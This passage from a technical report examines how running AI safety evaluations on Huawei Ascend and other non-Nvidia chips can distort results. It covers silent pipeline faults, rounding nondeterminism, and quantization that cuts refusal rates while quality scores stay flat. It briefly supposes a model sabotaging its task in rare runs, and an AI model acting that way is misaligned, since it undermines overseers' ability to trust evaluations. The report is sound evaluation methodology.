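The most worrying fault was in the image model's pipeline. Most language models pass a single stream of intermediate values from layer to layer, but V4 passes several in parallel, each holding different information. At the boundary between the two groups of devices, the plugin merged these streams into one, and the second group copied the merged stream into each stream's place. The later layers therefore received identical copies, and the model kept producing output that was wrong. Yu fixed this by passing all the streams across the boundary and merging them only after the last layer.

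A damaged model can still answer fluently, so evaluators may miss the fault and include its answers in the results, whereas they would notice a crash and fix it. In a test of hacking skill, the damage would probably make the model look less capable, and an evaluator might report a dangerous model as harmless. If the damaged model is grading the answers, it may return correctly formatted verdicts with the wrong scores.

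A service that starts successfully may still fail on real requests, because the start-up checks run different code. The pipeline faults had gone unnoticed because the standard set-up for this model used no pipeline. Features that work alone may still fail in a combination that nobody has tried. Evaluators are likely to create such combinations because they fine-tune models, alter their activations and run them with unusual settings.

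Yu recommends running the same input through a trusted implementation and comparing the intermediate values layer by layer. It could run on Nvidia chips, on an ordinary processor or in the model's original framework, so an evaluator without Nvidia hardware can still make the comparison. An ordinary processor would be far too slow for a whole benchmark, but a few short prompts should be enough to find a fault like this one.

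Yu's study is limited because it is one author's account of one machine and one line of the software, and he picked models that would strain it. He reports no matching run on Nvidia chips, so his throughput figures don't show how much slower Ascend is. He also used an early version of the software. He ran V4 on version 0.13 of the plugin, the version used in vLLM's installation guide, *DeepSeek-V4*, but the release notes announce full V4 support only with version 0.20.2 in June 2026. Version 0.21 fixed several of V4's pipeline faults two weeks later, and the plugin has since reached at least version 0.25, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*.

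Newer versions have also had silent faults. The vLLM notes for July's version 0.23 list a fix for corrupted output from certain Qwen models when the engine reused stored work from earlier prompts. They also list unresolved problems, including one that could make one large Qwen model alternate between correct and incorrect outputs on the Ascend 950, and another that could turn an error into an empty reply marked as successful. A harness that checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests might count that empty reply as a refusal, which would make the model look safer than it is. Evaluators can guard against these problems by treating empty replies as errors and running part of the test twice.

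A list of known bugs does not show how often users encounter them, and any stack less widely used than Nvidia's can have similar problems. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), for example, describes restoring correct output from the same DeepSeek model on an older chip from AMD, an American company.

### How many chips a large model needs

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which CAISI tested on Nvidia chips, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,600 GB. Holding them requires at least 12 H200s with 141 GB of memory each, or 25 Ascend devices with 64 GB each.

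However, DeepSeek released the model in a more compact form. Like most very large models, V4-Pro is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that most of its weights belong to separate blocks, called experts, and only a few of these process any given token. DeepSeek stored the experts in FP4 and the rest of the weights in FP8. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide centred on Nvidia and AMD chips, the preview version takes up about 865 GB and the official August release about 893 GB. The chip counts in the third column below apply to both versions.

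| Chip | Needed to hold 1,600 GB (all weights at 8 bits) | Needed to hold the released weights | Number in vLLM's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, 141 GB | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Ascend, 128 GB | 13 | 7 | 16 |
| Ascend, 64 GB | 25 | 14 | 32 |

The Ascend figures in the last column come from vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* guide for Huawei's chips, which uses a converted version of the weights. Each Ascend set-up has 2,048 GB of memory, compared with 1,128 GB for eight H200s. The guide doesn't explain the difference. Converted weights, working memory and the need to use whole eight-card machines may each account for part of it.

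A model needs working memory mainly to store intermediate results for all the text it has read and written so far. Each of the sixteen devices in Yu's machine had about 59 GB of usable memory, and the preview weights of V4-Pro would fill 54 GB of it, leaving only about 5 GB per device for working memory.

Chips that can't calculate in FP4 need a workaround. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, explains that FP8 covers a wider range of values than FP4. Software can therefore expand the experts to FP8 without losing information, as long as the scaling factors of neighbouring blocks are not too far apart. But storing all the weights in FP8 brings the total back to roughly 1,600 GB. The project on the older AMD chip instead kept the experts in FP4 and unpacked them during the calculation, which takes extra time.

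On older Ascend chips, vLLM uses specially converted weights. vLLM reports that the preview version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 89.90% on the science test GPQA, measured with AISBench. The newer Ascend 950DT runs the smaller V4-Flash with DeepSeek's original, unconverted weights, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* guide.

A model can fit in memory and still lack space for its full reasoning. V4-Pro's strongest reasoning mode needs space for at least 393,216 tokens. The H200 set-up allows 800,000, but the ordinary commands in the Ascend guide allow only 135,000, so an evaluator who copied them could cut the model off while it was still reasoning and underestimate what it can do. The guide also has a set-up for about a million tokens, but it uses 32 Ascend cards of 128 GB and lets each group of devices handle only two requests at a time.

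### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to bring out dangerous abilities takes much more memory than running it. A common method for updating every weight needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the corrections to them and the running averages that steady the training. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, which two 64 GB devices could just hold, before counting the memory for the training text. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs 25,600 GB, or 400 such devices. LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the model, avoids most of this memory use.

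A single Ascend server is enough to train a small model. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) used eight Ascend 910Bs to train a 7-billion-parameter Huawei model to reason more briefly, without making it less accurate. PyTorch's tool for speeding up code, torch.compile, didn't support the chip and had to be turned off. The model also ran without its layers split across devices, and its code was changed so that vLLM could manage its memory. An evaluator could use much the same set-up to train a small model on hacking tasks, with a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded.

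Larger models take more work, as *SLAI T-Rex* showed with V4-Pro. *MindVL* introduced its own training framework for Ascend because popular frameworks built on CUDA could not use the chip directly and simple adaptations were too slow.

Support in vLLM-Ascend depends on the model. In June 2026 its developers added LoRA for some Qwen3.5 models, but LoRA on Meta's Llama models could still fail because two tables of numbers had mismatched sizes. They also added a way to send newly trained weights to the serving engine during reinforcement learning without Nvidia's communication library.

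The training program and the serving engine may also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which can disrupt reinforcement learning. In June, vLLM-Ascend added support for a method of keeping them consistent, but it depended on a software package that was not yet public. If a training run fails for such reasons, a safety evaluator could easily conclude that the model lacks the ability. First training the model on a harmless skill that other teams have already taught it on Nvidia chips would help to distinguish a technical failure from a lack of ability.

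### Reading a model's internal activity

PyTorch lets researchers attach *hooks* to a model, small pieces of code that copy or change a layer's output while the model runs. Hooks don't depend on the chip, so basic white-box work should work on Ascend wherever the model runs in ordinary PyTorch. It won't work in a serving engine that replays a recorded graph, because the chip runs the whole graph without returning to the Python code that contains the hooks. Running the operators one at a time, as Yu did with the image model, avoids this but is slower.

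Researchers can also do much of the analysis on another machine. They can record a model's activations on Ascend and fit a probe on an ordinary processor, so a missing least-squares operator is not a major obstacle. The activations fit easily on a disk. If each layer outputs 7,000 numbers per token, stored at 16 bits each, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up 14 GB. Steering the model then happens on the Ascend machine, but it only requires adding a set of numbers to the activations.

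Some methods also need *gradients*, which measure how much each internal value affects the output. Calculating them means working backwards through the model, which requires a second kernel for each specialised operator. Serving engines don't need these backward kernels and often lack them. Even if a new model runs correctly on Ascend, gradient methods may not work on it until someone writes the missing kernels or replaces the specialised operators with slower, standard ones.

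Many tools rely on CUDA in ways that are easy to fix. With Inspect, for instance, an Ascend user would have to choose the device by hand. Tools with their own CUDA kernels are harder to port, because someone has to rewrite those kernels.

On the Chinese side, DeepLink offers ditorch, an add-on meant to let ordinary PyTorch code run on Chinese chips after two import lines. Its compatibility table lists Huawei and six other Chinese chipmakers, including Cambricon and Hygon. One of its tools records the real inputs and outputs of operators while a model trains. Others check the operators' numerical precision or move chosen operators to the CPU. DeepLink made these tools for debugging, but they collect the same kind of data as white-box research and could help find silent faults. The list of supported models is less current than the list of chips. It includes Llama 3 and Qwen3, but support for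 DeepSeek V3 was still in development.

### What portability layers can and can't carry over

Several projects aim to let programmers write code once and run it on many kinds of chips, each working at a particular level of the software stack.

| Layer | What carries over | What stays specific to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch with torch_npu | Model code that uses standard operators; hooks | The add-on, the CANN version, missing operators |
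| MindSpore | Code already written for MindSpore | PyTorch models and tools need rewriting |
| ONNX | A finished model's calculations | New operators; most fine-tuning and white-box work |
| Triton | The core calculation in a kernel | Device commands, division of work, tuning |
| TileLang | The source code of a kernel | Compiler support and tuning |
| FlagOS | A shared library of operators | A compiler for each chip, and tuning |
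| DeepInfer | The serving engine and its handling of requests | Kernels and communication between chips |

PyTorch is the most useful of these for evaluators, because most research tools already use it. MindSpore works closely with Ascend hardware, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) notes, but evaluators who switch to it give up most PyTorch tools. The same paper describes Huawei's support for ONNX, a file format for exchanging finished models between frameworks. ONNX is better suited to question-and-answer tests of established model designs than to work on new models with unusual operators.

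Triton works one level lower, on individual kernels. Triton-Ascend's *GPU Triton算子迁移*, a guide to moving Triton kernels from other chips to Ascend, tells programmers to keep the main calculation and start by replacing the commands that refer to CUDA. They then have to divide the work differently. On an Nvidia chip, programmers usually launch a great many small tasks and let the hardware distribute them. On Ascend, they should match the number of tasks to the number of physical cores, or the kernel may run slowly, and they can never launch more than 65,535 tasks.

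DeepSeek has used TileLang to support several chips. When it released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, it published kernels in both TileLang and CUDA and recommended TileLang for research prototypes, Tom's Hardware reported. Cambricon and Hygon also supported the model on their chips. FlagOS, a project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, goes further by combining a library of operators written in Triton with a compiler for many makers' chips. It could help evaluators who have to use one of China's less common accelerators, but each chip still needs its own compiler support and correctness checks.

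DeepSeek's serving engine, DeepInfer, covers more of the stack than any kernel language. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026), it runs on both Ascend and Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek released it with a component that prepares requests and processes replies the same way its own service does. That removes two common reasons scores differ between stacks, the choice of engine and prompt formatting.

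When DeepInfer was released in October, it supported only one model, a version of V4.1 Flash. An industry researcher told Science and Technology Daily in December that DeepSeek has also kept back some parts of its live service, such as the system that balances requests between many copies of the model. A small evaluator can manage without those parts. It could run V4.1 Flash on the same engine on one Ascend 950 system and one Nvidia Blackwell system, changing only the chip and the code written for it.

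## Does the same model give the same test results on different chips?

Using the same serving engine on Ascend and Nvidia chips removes many of the differences between two tests, but long answers will still rarely match word for word. Average scores are usually within a point or two of each other. Whether exact wording or average scores matter more depends on what an evaluator needs to reproduce.

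The strictest standard is *identical text*, with every token matching, which an auditor needs to replay a particular conversation. A looser standard is *identical verdicts*, where the model gets the same questions right on both chips, though its wording may vary. The loosest is an *equal average score*, which a model can reach on two chips while getting different questions right. Average scores are enough for a general comparison of two models, but a finding based on one alarming answer requires at least the same verdict on that question.

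### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, which means that between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257. That is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks 256. The order of the additions therefore changes the total:

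- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Chips usually lose less than this because they keep running totals in a more precise format and round to BF16 afterwards. But each number a layer produces is typically a sum of thousands of products, which the chip splits among many units working in parallel, and different kernels split it differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a tuning program to search for the fastest settings for nine sizes of matrix multiplication on three Nvidia chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The program chose the same settings on all three chips for only three of the nine sizes. Nvidia's matrix units also round in undocumented ways that vary from one generation to the next.

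None of this is a malfunction, unlike the pipeline fault that Yu found on Ascend. Two healthy chips can give slightly different totals.

### How a rounding difference changes an answer

A tiny difference can change a model's answer when two possible next words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same model on the same question. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Both runs used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token and so should, in theory, give the same answer every time. Instead, the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have". From then on, the model was continuing two different texts, so it could choose a different method or make a different mistake in each.

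Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens. A gap of 0.1 means that the first token is about 10% more likely than the second, and about 1% of tokens had a smaller gap. When the model ran in BF16, moving it from one Nvidia chip to another typically shifted the gap by 0.063, and half of such shifts raise the second token's score relative to the first's.

These figures imply that any given token has a roughly 0.3% chance of changing. If that chance is *p*, an answer of *L* tokens has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L* chance of changing somewhere, which is about 60% for 300 tokens and 95% for 1,000. The formula is rough because it treats every token as independent, but Cooper and colleagues' typical prediction with it was within a factor of 1.5 of the rate they measured.

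More precise arithmetic makes changed tokens rarer. In the same measurements, each tenfold reduction in rounding noise reduced the number of changed tokens tenfold, but there was no noise level below which the changes stopped.

### Differences between Nvidia chips

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these changes affect scores. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in twelve set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia chip (L40S and A100), two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Batch size changes the shape of the matrices and therefore how the chip divides the work.

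The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, its BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, so the best and worst set-ups were at least 17 points apart. The length of its answer to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format, neither the accuracy nor the length varied.

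The same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500. With more problems, lucky and unlucky changes mostly cancel out. The two models that don't reason at length varied by less than 2 points even on AIME. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several randomly sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 takes twice as much memory as BF16, so they also developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32.

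In September 2026 Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison on the A100, L40S and H100, using three small models and four tests. In ordinary BF16, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems. LayerCast cut this to about half a percent at most. Cooper and colleagues then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on every chip. With these, the text was identical for every problem in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test, and for all but one problem in the twelfth.

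They also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, some chips received a different prompt from others. In one case, the hardware appeared to have changed the answers to up to 37.6% of problems, but no answers differed when every prompt used the same date. Evaluators in Beijing and Washington could have the same problem on a large scale. If their servers use local time, their dates differ for at least half of every day.

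Different text often leads to the same test result, but how often depends on the task. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the chip the same and switched between two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. The text of 49% to 100% of answers changed. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text for only 26.2% of tasks, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 97.6% of tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19% of the same model's answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. The difference between the tests may arise because two differently written programs can do the same thing, while one different step in a calculation can change the final number.

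### Accelerators from five companies

All the chips in those tests came from Nvidia. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared accelerators from five companies, including Huawei, in what they describe as the first such study. They collected about 4,000 real model designs, mostly from public libraries, and used a program to cut them into pieces and join random pieces into new models of about 1,000 operations each. The program trimmed or padded a piece's output when it was the wrong size for the next piece, and swapped some operators for similar ones.

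Wen and colleagues ran 100,000 of these synthetic models on each accelerator, using the same random inputs and precision, and 87,840 ran successfully on all five. They counted a model's output as matching the Nvidia H200's if every number in it differed by no more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the number's size.

| Accelerator | Operators with hardware acceleration | Synthetic models agreeing with the H200 |
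|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 488 | (baseline) |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 99.8% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 99.6% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 95% |
| Apple M4 Pro (Mac) | 332 | 86% |

Huawei's Ascend chip accelerated about 17% fewer operators than Nvidia's. The missing ones included operators for compressed weights, some specialised attention kernels and advanced linear algebra. Most of the Ascend operators also couldn't handle 64-bit decimal numbers. Some stopped with an error, while others silently converted the numbers to a less precise format.

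To find the causes of disagreement, Wen and colleagues compared outputs one operator at a time in a sample of cases, stopping at the first operator whose output differed. On Huawei's chip they found 13 faulty operators. One was supposed to return positions in a table as 64-bit integers but returned 8-bit ones, which can't count past 255. Most of the 13 had "backward" in their names, meaning that they calculate gradients. A fault in one of these could spoil fine-tuning or white-box work even if the model answers questions well.

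Other differences came from calculations with no defined answer. For example, when dividing a positive integer by zero, Nvidia's chip returned 4,294,967,295, the Mac returned 0, and AMD's chip returned the original number plus one.

Wen and colleagues also tried PyTorch's tools for compiling a model into faster code. After compilation, about 1.1% of models gave noticeably different results on the Huawei and Apple chips, even though their results had matched on every chip before. An evaluator who wants reliable results on Ascend may therefore prefer the slower, uncompiled mode.

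The 5% disagreement on Ascend does not mean that 5% of a language model's answers would change. Wen and colleagues tested random combinations drawn from 397 operators, while a language model repeatedly uses a much smaller set. If that set includes a faulty operator, the fault may affect every answer; otherwise it affects none. Wen and colleagues also counted numerical differences even when they would not have changed a model's choice of word. By the same tolerance, even two Nvidia chips would usually disagree when running a language model in BF16, because the typical shift Cooper and colleagues measured is many times larger than the tolerance.

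The 5% figure could also understate the problem for large models. Each synthetic model ran on a single chip, so the study could not detect faults in how chips exchange data, which is where Yu's silent fault lay. The study also used mid-2025 software, and Huawei has released several versions since.

### Converting a model to fewer bits

Evaluators often can't use the same precision on both stacks. DeepSeek's FP8 models, for example, run in INT8 on the Ascend 910C. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) says the main difficulty in converting them is that their activations span a range 10 to 100 times wider than their weights. INT8 has only 256 evenly spaced levels, so a scale wide enough for the largest activations leaves few levels for the rest. Engineers get around this by dividing the activations by some factor and multiplying the corresponding weights by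 the same factor, which keeps the product the same. For example, 100 × 0.02 becomes 10 × 0.2.

*A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several conversion methods on the Ascend 910B, using four reasoning models and five tests covering mathematics, science and programming. The table shows each version's average score over the five tests, in per cent.

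| Model | BF16 | 8-bit (SmoothQuant) | 8-bit (FlatQuant) | 4-bit weights only (AWQ) | 4-bit weights and activations (FlatQuant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.9 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 11.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 37.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.1 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 32.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.8 | 79.9 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 64.8 |

The five BF16 scores that Luo and colleagues list for QwQ-32B average 77.76, not the 81.29 they report. The higher figure makes every conversion look harmful. With the correct average, the three larger models lost at most about 1.5 points when converted to 8 bits, while the smallest lost 5 to 8 points.

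Storing only the weights in 4 bits also worked fairly well for the larger models, but reducing the activations to 4 bits as well did severe damage. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on a set of 120 AIME problems fell from 57.50% to 4.17%, and some of the damaged models failed to end their answers.

The same paper has a rare comparison of one model at the same precision on Ascend and another chip. LLaMA-3-8B in BF16 averaged 73.31% over six short question-and-answer tests on Ascend, and 73.23% on a device that Luo and colleagues call only "X2000". The 8-bit versions were also close, with 73.02% on Ascend and 73.28% on the X2000. But the standard 4-bit recipe gave 71.23% on the X2000 and only 29.21% on Ascend, so an evaluator who followed the same instructions on both chips would have ended up with a broken model on Ascend. Extensive tuning raised the Ascend score to 67.19%.

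### A claimed reproduction on 30 questions

Developers of Chinese evaluation tools have also tried to show that models running on Ascend chips reproduce published scores. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1's Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2*, subtitled "100% Paper Reproduction", describes a test of R1 on Ascend servers after conversion to W8A8 (8-bit weights and activations). The converted model scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 (DeepSeek had reported 79.8%) and 97.6% on MATH-500 (DeepSeek had reported 97.3%).

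The AIME result is weaker evidence than it looks. The AISBench team ran the 30-question test only once, so each question was worth 3.3 points and the closest possible scores to DeepSeek's 79.8% were 76.7%, 80.0% and 83.3%. The team used temperature 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token, while DeepSeek averaged many runs at temperature 0.6, which adds some randomness to the choice of tokens. The AISBench team also switched off the setting that makes communication between the chips deterministic, so a second run might have given a different score.

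*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) reports repeated tests of DeepSeek's V3-0324 through the official service, in which the AIME score varied by about 4.3 points and the MATH-500 score by 0.9. If R1 varies by a similar amount, even a perfect copy would often miss AISBench's target of coming within one question on AIME. The MATH-500 match is more convincing because the scores differ by the equivalent of one or two questions out of 500.

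### How large a difference 500 questions can reveal

Suppose a model answers about half of 500 questions correctly on each of two chips. If the evaluator drew a separate random sample of questions for each chip, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6.2 points, so the evaluator could easily miss a real drop of five points.

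Using the same questions on both chips gives a more precise comparison, because only questions whose verdict changes affect the difference in scores. If 10% of verdicts flip on a 500-question test, with 25 answers going from right to wrong and 25 the other way, the standard error falls to √(0.10 / 500), or about 1.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.8 points. If 35 answers got worse and only 15 got better, the score would drop by 4 points, and the evaluator could be fairly confident that something other than chance had caused the drop.

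Calculating the smaller margin of error requires the verdict on every question from both chips. If evaluators publish only each chip's average, readers don't know how many verdicts flipped and must use the wider margin. Even when both chips are tested on the same questions, if 10% of verdicts flip, narrowing the margin to 1 percentage point would take about 3,800 questions.

Some verdicts also flip between two runs on the same chip, so an evaluator comparing chips needs to repeat the test on one of them. If 8% of verdicts flip on the same chip and 10% flip between chips, the change of chip explains few of the flips.

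### Average scores on Chinese chips

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports the most careful large comparison. It compares DeepSeek-R1 running in INT8 on Ascend 910 chips with DeepSeek's official service, using the same questions, prompts and settings. The comparison covers 16 tests, with the two smallest run 32 times each. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 78.96% on Ascend and 78.12% through the official service. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 71.66% on Ascend and 71.77% through the official service. The difference was less than 1 point in 14 of the 16 tests, and the largest was 2.1 points, in Ascend's favour. Averaged over all 16, the Ascend version scored about 0.1 points higher.

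The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the chip, because the official service used a different numerical precision and inference engine, and DeepSeek could have changed the service at any time. The people who ran the tests had also built the Ascend system. But a serious loss of ability would almost certainly have shown up in at least one of the 16 tests.

FlagRelease, a platform built on the Beijing academy's FlagOS software, publishes many smaller comparisons with Nvidia chips. Its *Qwen3-32B-ascend-FlagOS* lists five tests, most or all of them run once. Four of the Ascend scores were within 1.4 points of the H100 scores, and the fifth, on AIME, differed by one question. The Ascend weights may have been in W8A8 format, judging by their folder name.

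FlagRelease's *Hy3-iluvatar-FlagOS* reports a larger gap. The model Hy3 scored 94.6% on MATH-500 on Nvidia hardware and 90.6% on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar, a difference of 20 questions. At scores this high, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 3.2 points even if the two runs are treated as separate samples of questions, so the drop is probably real. In FlagRelease's *Hy3-zhenwu-FlagOS*, the same model lost only 0.8 points on another Chinese chip.

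Scores on these pages also depend heavily on the test set-up. On Nvidia hardware, Hy3 scored 83.33% on GPQA-Diamond in the Zhenwu and Iluvatar comparisons, but 66.16% in FlagRelease's *Hy3-hygon-FlagOS*. This 17-point gap between Nvidia baselines is far larger than any gap between Nvidia and a Chinese chip for this model. FlagRelease doesn't explain it, but a different answer length or scoring method could be responsible. AISBench's guide to replicating published scores includes a sample function that looks for "Answer", a colon and a letter from A to D. It would mark a correct reply of "the answer is C" as wrong.

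Changing the kernels can matter as much as changing the chip. FlagRelease's *DeepSeek-R1-FlagOS-Nvidia-BF16* compares R1 on an H100 with the usual CUDA kernels and with FlagOS's. Switching to FlagOS's kernels lowered R1's AIME score from 76.67% to 70.00%, a difference of two questions, but raised its MATH-500 score by 1.6 points. In FlagRelease's *DeepSeek-R1-FlagOS-Metax-BF16*, the same model on a chip from the Chinese company MetaX matched the 76.67% that the H100 scored on AIME with CUDA kernels. Scores can also change with the number of cards a model is split across. Ascend-SACT's *Qwen3.5-27B 精度评测报告* (2026), an accuracy report, gives GPQA-Diamond scores of 84.85% on eight Ascend cards and 84.34% on four, a difference of one question out of 198.

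The clearest failure is in FlagRelease's *DeepSeek-R1-FlagOS-Iluvatar-INT8*. R1 scored 89.00% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, on an H100, but only 80.31% in INT8 on an Iluvatar chip. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, fell by 3.2 points. R1 lost only 0.2 points on MMLU in INT8 on Ascend, so the number of bits alone can't explain the drop. GSM8K scores barely moved, from 95.75% to 95.53%, so an evaluator who used GSM8K as the anchor benchmark would have missed the problem.

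### Which standard holds between chipmakers

Nobody has shown that a large language model produces identical text on Nvidia and Ascend chips. Cooper and colleagues have come closest with the kernels they wrote, but they tested these only on Nvidia chips and describe matching results across different makers' chips as an open problem.

The published comparisons give averages rather than results for each question, so they don't show whether individual verdicts agree. In the test by Du and colleagues, 19% of one small model's verdicts flipped on a single chip, which suggests that verdicts could often differ between chips from different makers on some tasks. Larger models' verdicts may flip less often, especially on questions that are easy for them.

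The best-supported finding is that average scores are similar across chips. On Ascend chips, a model in BF16 or carefully converted to 8 bits usually scores within a point or two of its score on other chips. This evidence comes mostly from tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It includes no long agentic tests and no measures of safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

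No public test appears to have run a current frontier model on both Nvidia and Ascend chips with the same precision, engine and settings. The R1 comparison used a large model but at different precisions. The LLaMA comparison kept the precision the same, but the model was small and the second chip was unnamed. FlagRelease has published Ascend scores for the newer GLM-5, but it compares a version with 4-bit weights against figures from the developer's own report. The two AIME scores in that comparison also come from different years' exams.

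A matched test should be easier now that the Ascend 950DT can run V4-Flash without converting its weights.

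## Can a change of chip or precision change a safety finding?

Average scores change little across chips, partly because answers that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong. Many safety findings are not averages, so this offsetting does not keep them stable.

Some safety findings depend on a threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A model that solves 49 on one chip and 51 on another has practically the same ability on both, but only the second result triggers the safeguards. Other findings depend on a rare event, such as a model sabotaging its task in two runs out of 1,000. If those two runs go differently on another chip, the finding disappears.

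Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its answer. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) searches only the first 250 characters of each response for refusal phrases, because refusals reliably appear early. If "I" (as in "I can't help") and "Sure" are almost equally likely as the first word, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer will usually be consistent with that word. Most prompts are not so finely balanced, so the effect on a safety finding depends on how many are.

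### Batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, May 2026) tests whether batch size, which affects rounding, also changes refusals. It combines four experiments that give a model the same prompt under different serving conditions, always with greedy decoding. The prompts include ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as well as harmful requests, to show whether safety answers change more often than others.

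The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batches of 1 to 32 requests. According to the automatic scoring, 0.51% of safety verdicts changed, compared with 0.14% of the others. But when a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real. The other 46 were scoring errors, for example where a model had merely reworded its refusal. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. (Seventeen flips among all 31,410 scored answers would be only 0.05%, so this estimate presumably refers to a smaller set.)

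In a second experiment, on 15 models, safety verdicts flipped no more often than other verdicts. The flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Of the flips between refusing and complying, 159 went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance, so batching made these models slightly more cautious overall. The type of safety training didn't predict which models were prone to flips. How often batching changed a model's text at all was a much better predictor, and an evaluator can measure it easily.

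The third experiment varied which other requests shared the batch. Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards compliance. This is only tentative evidence of a safety problem, because there were few flips and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. The experiment found no overall effect, though it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

The last experiment gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Kadadekar used an Nvidia H100 to rerun 55 cases in which a verdict had apparently flipped. With the usual kernels, 22 flipped again, but none did with *batch-invariant* kernels, which do the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. The text didn't change with those kernels either. Moving to another maker's chip also changes the order of the arithmetic, so it could plausibly cause the same kind of flip.

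Kadadekar concludes that batching is worth checking, but that evaluators should check quantization first because it matters much more. That ranking comes from companion studies on the same software, since these four experiments mostly concern batching.

### Quantization and refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) reports one of those larger effects. Developers who quantize a model often check that its answers are still good and assume that its safety behaviour is intact too. Kadadekar tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and number format. The six models had at most about 7 billion parameters. The formats included several levels of GGUF, a file format popular for running models locally, and two 4-bit methods of storing weights, AWQ and GPTQ.

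Kadadekar called a combination a "hidden danger" if, compared with the original model, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while quality either rose or fell no more than 2 points. Nine combinations met this definition, including seven of the eleven that used AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows those seven. Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference text.

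| Model | 4-bit method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |

A team that checked only quality would probably have approved all seven. The losses were smaller in the larger models, which is mildly reassuring about frontier models, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

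Refusal rates changed much less at 8 bits, by at most 2.6 points in the four models that Kadadekar tested in GGUF format. Ascend's W8A8 conversion stores both weights and activations in 8 bits, so this result applies to it only loosely.

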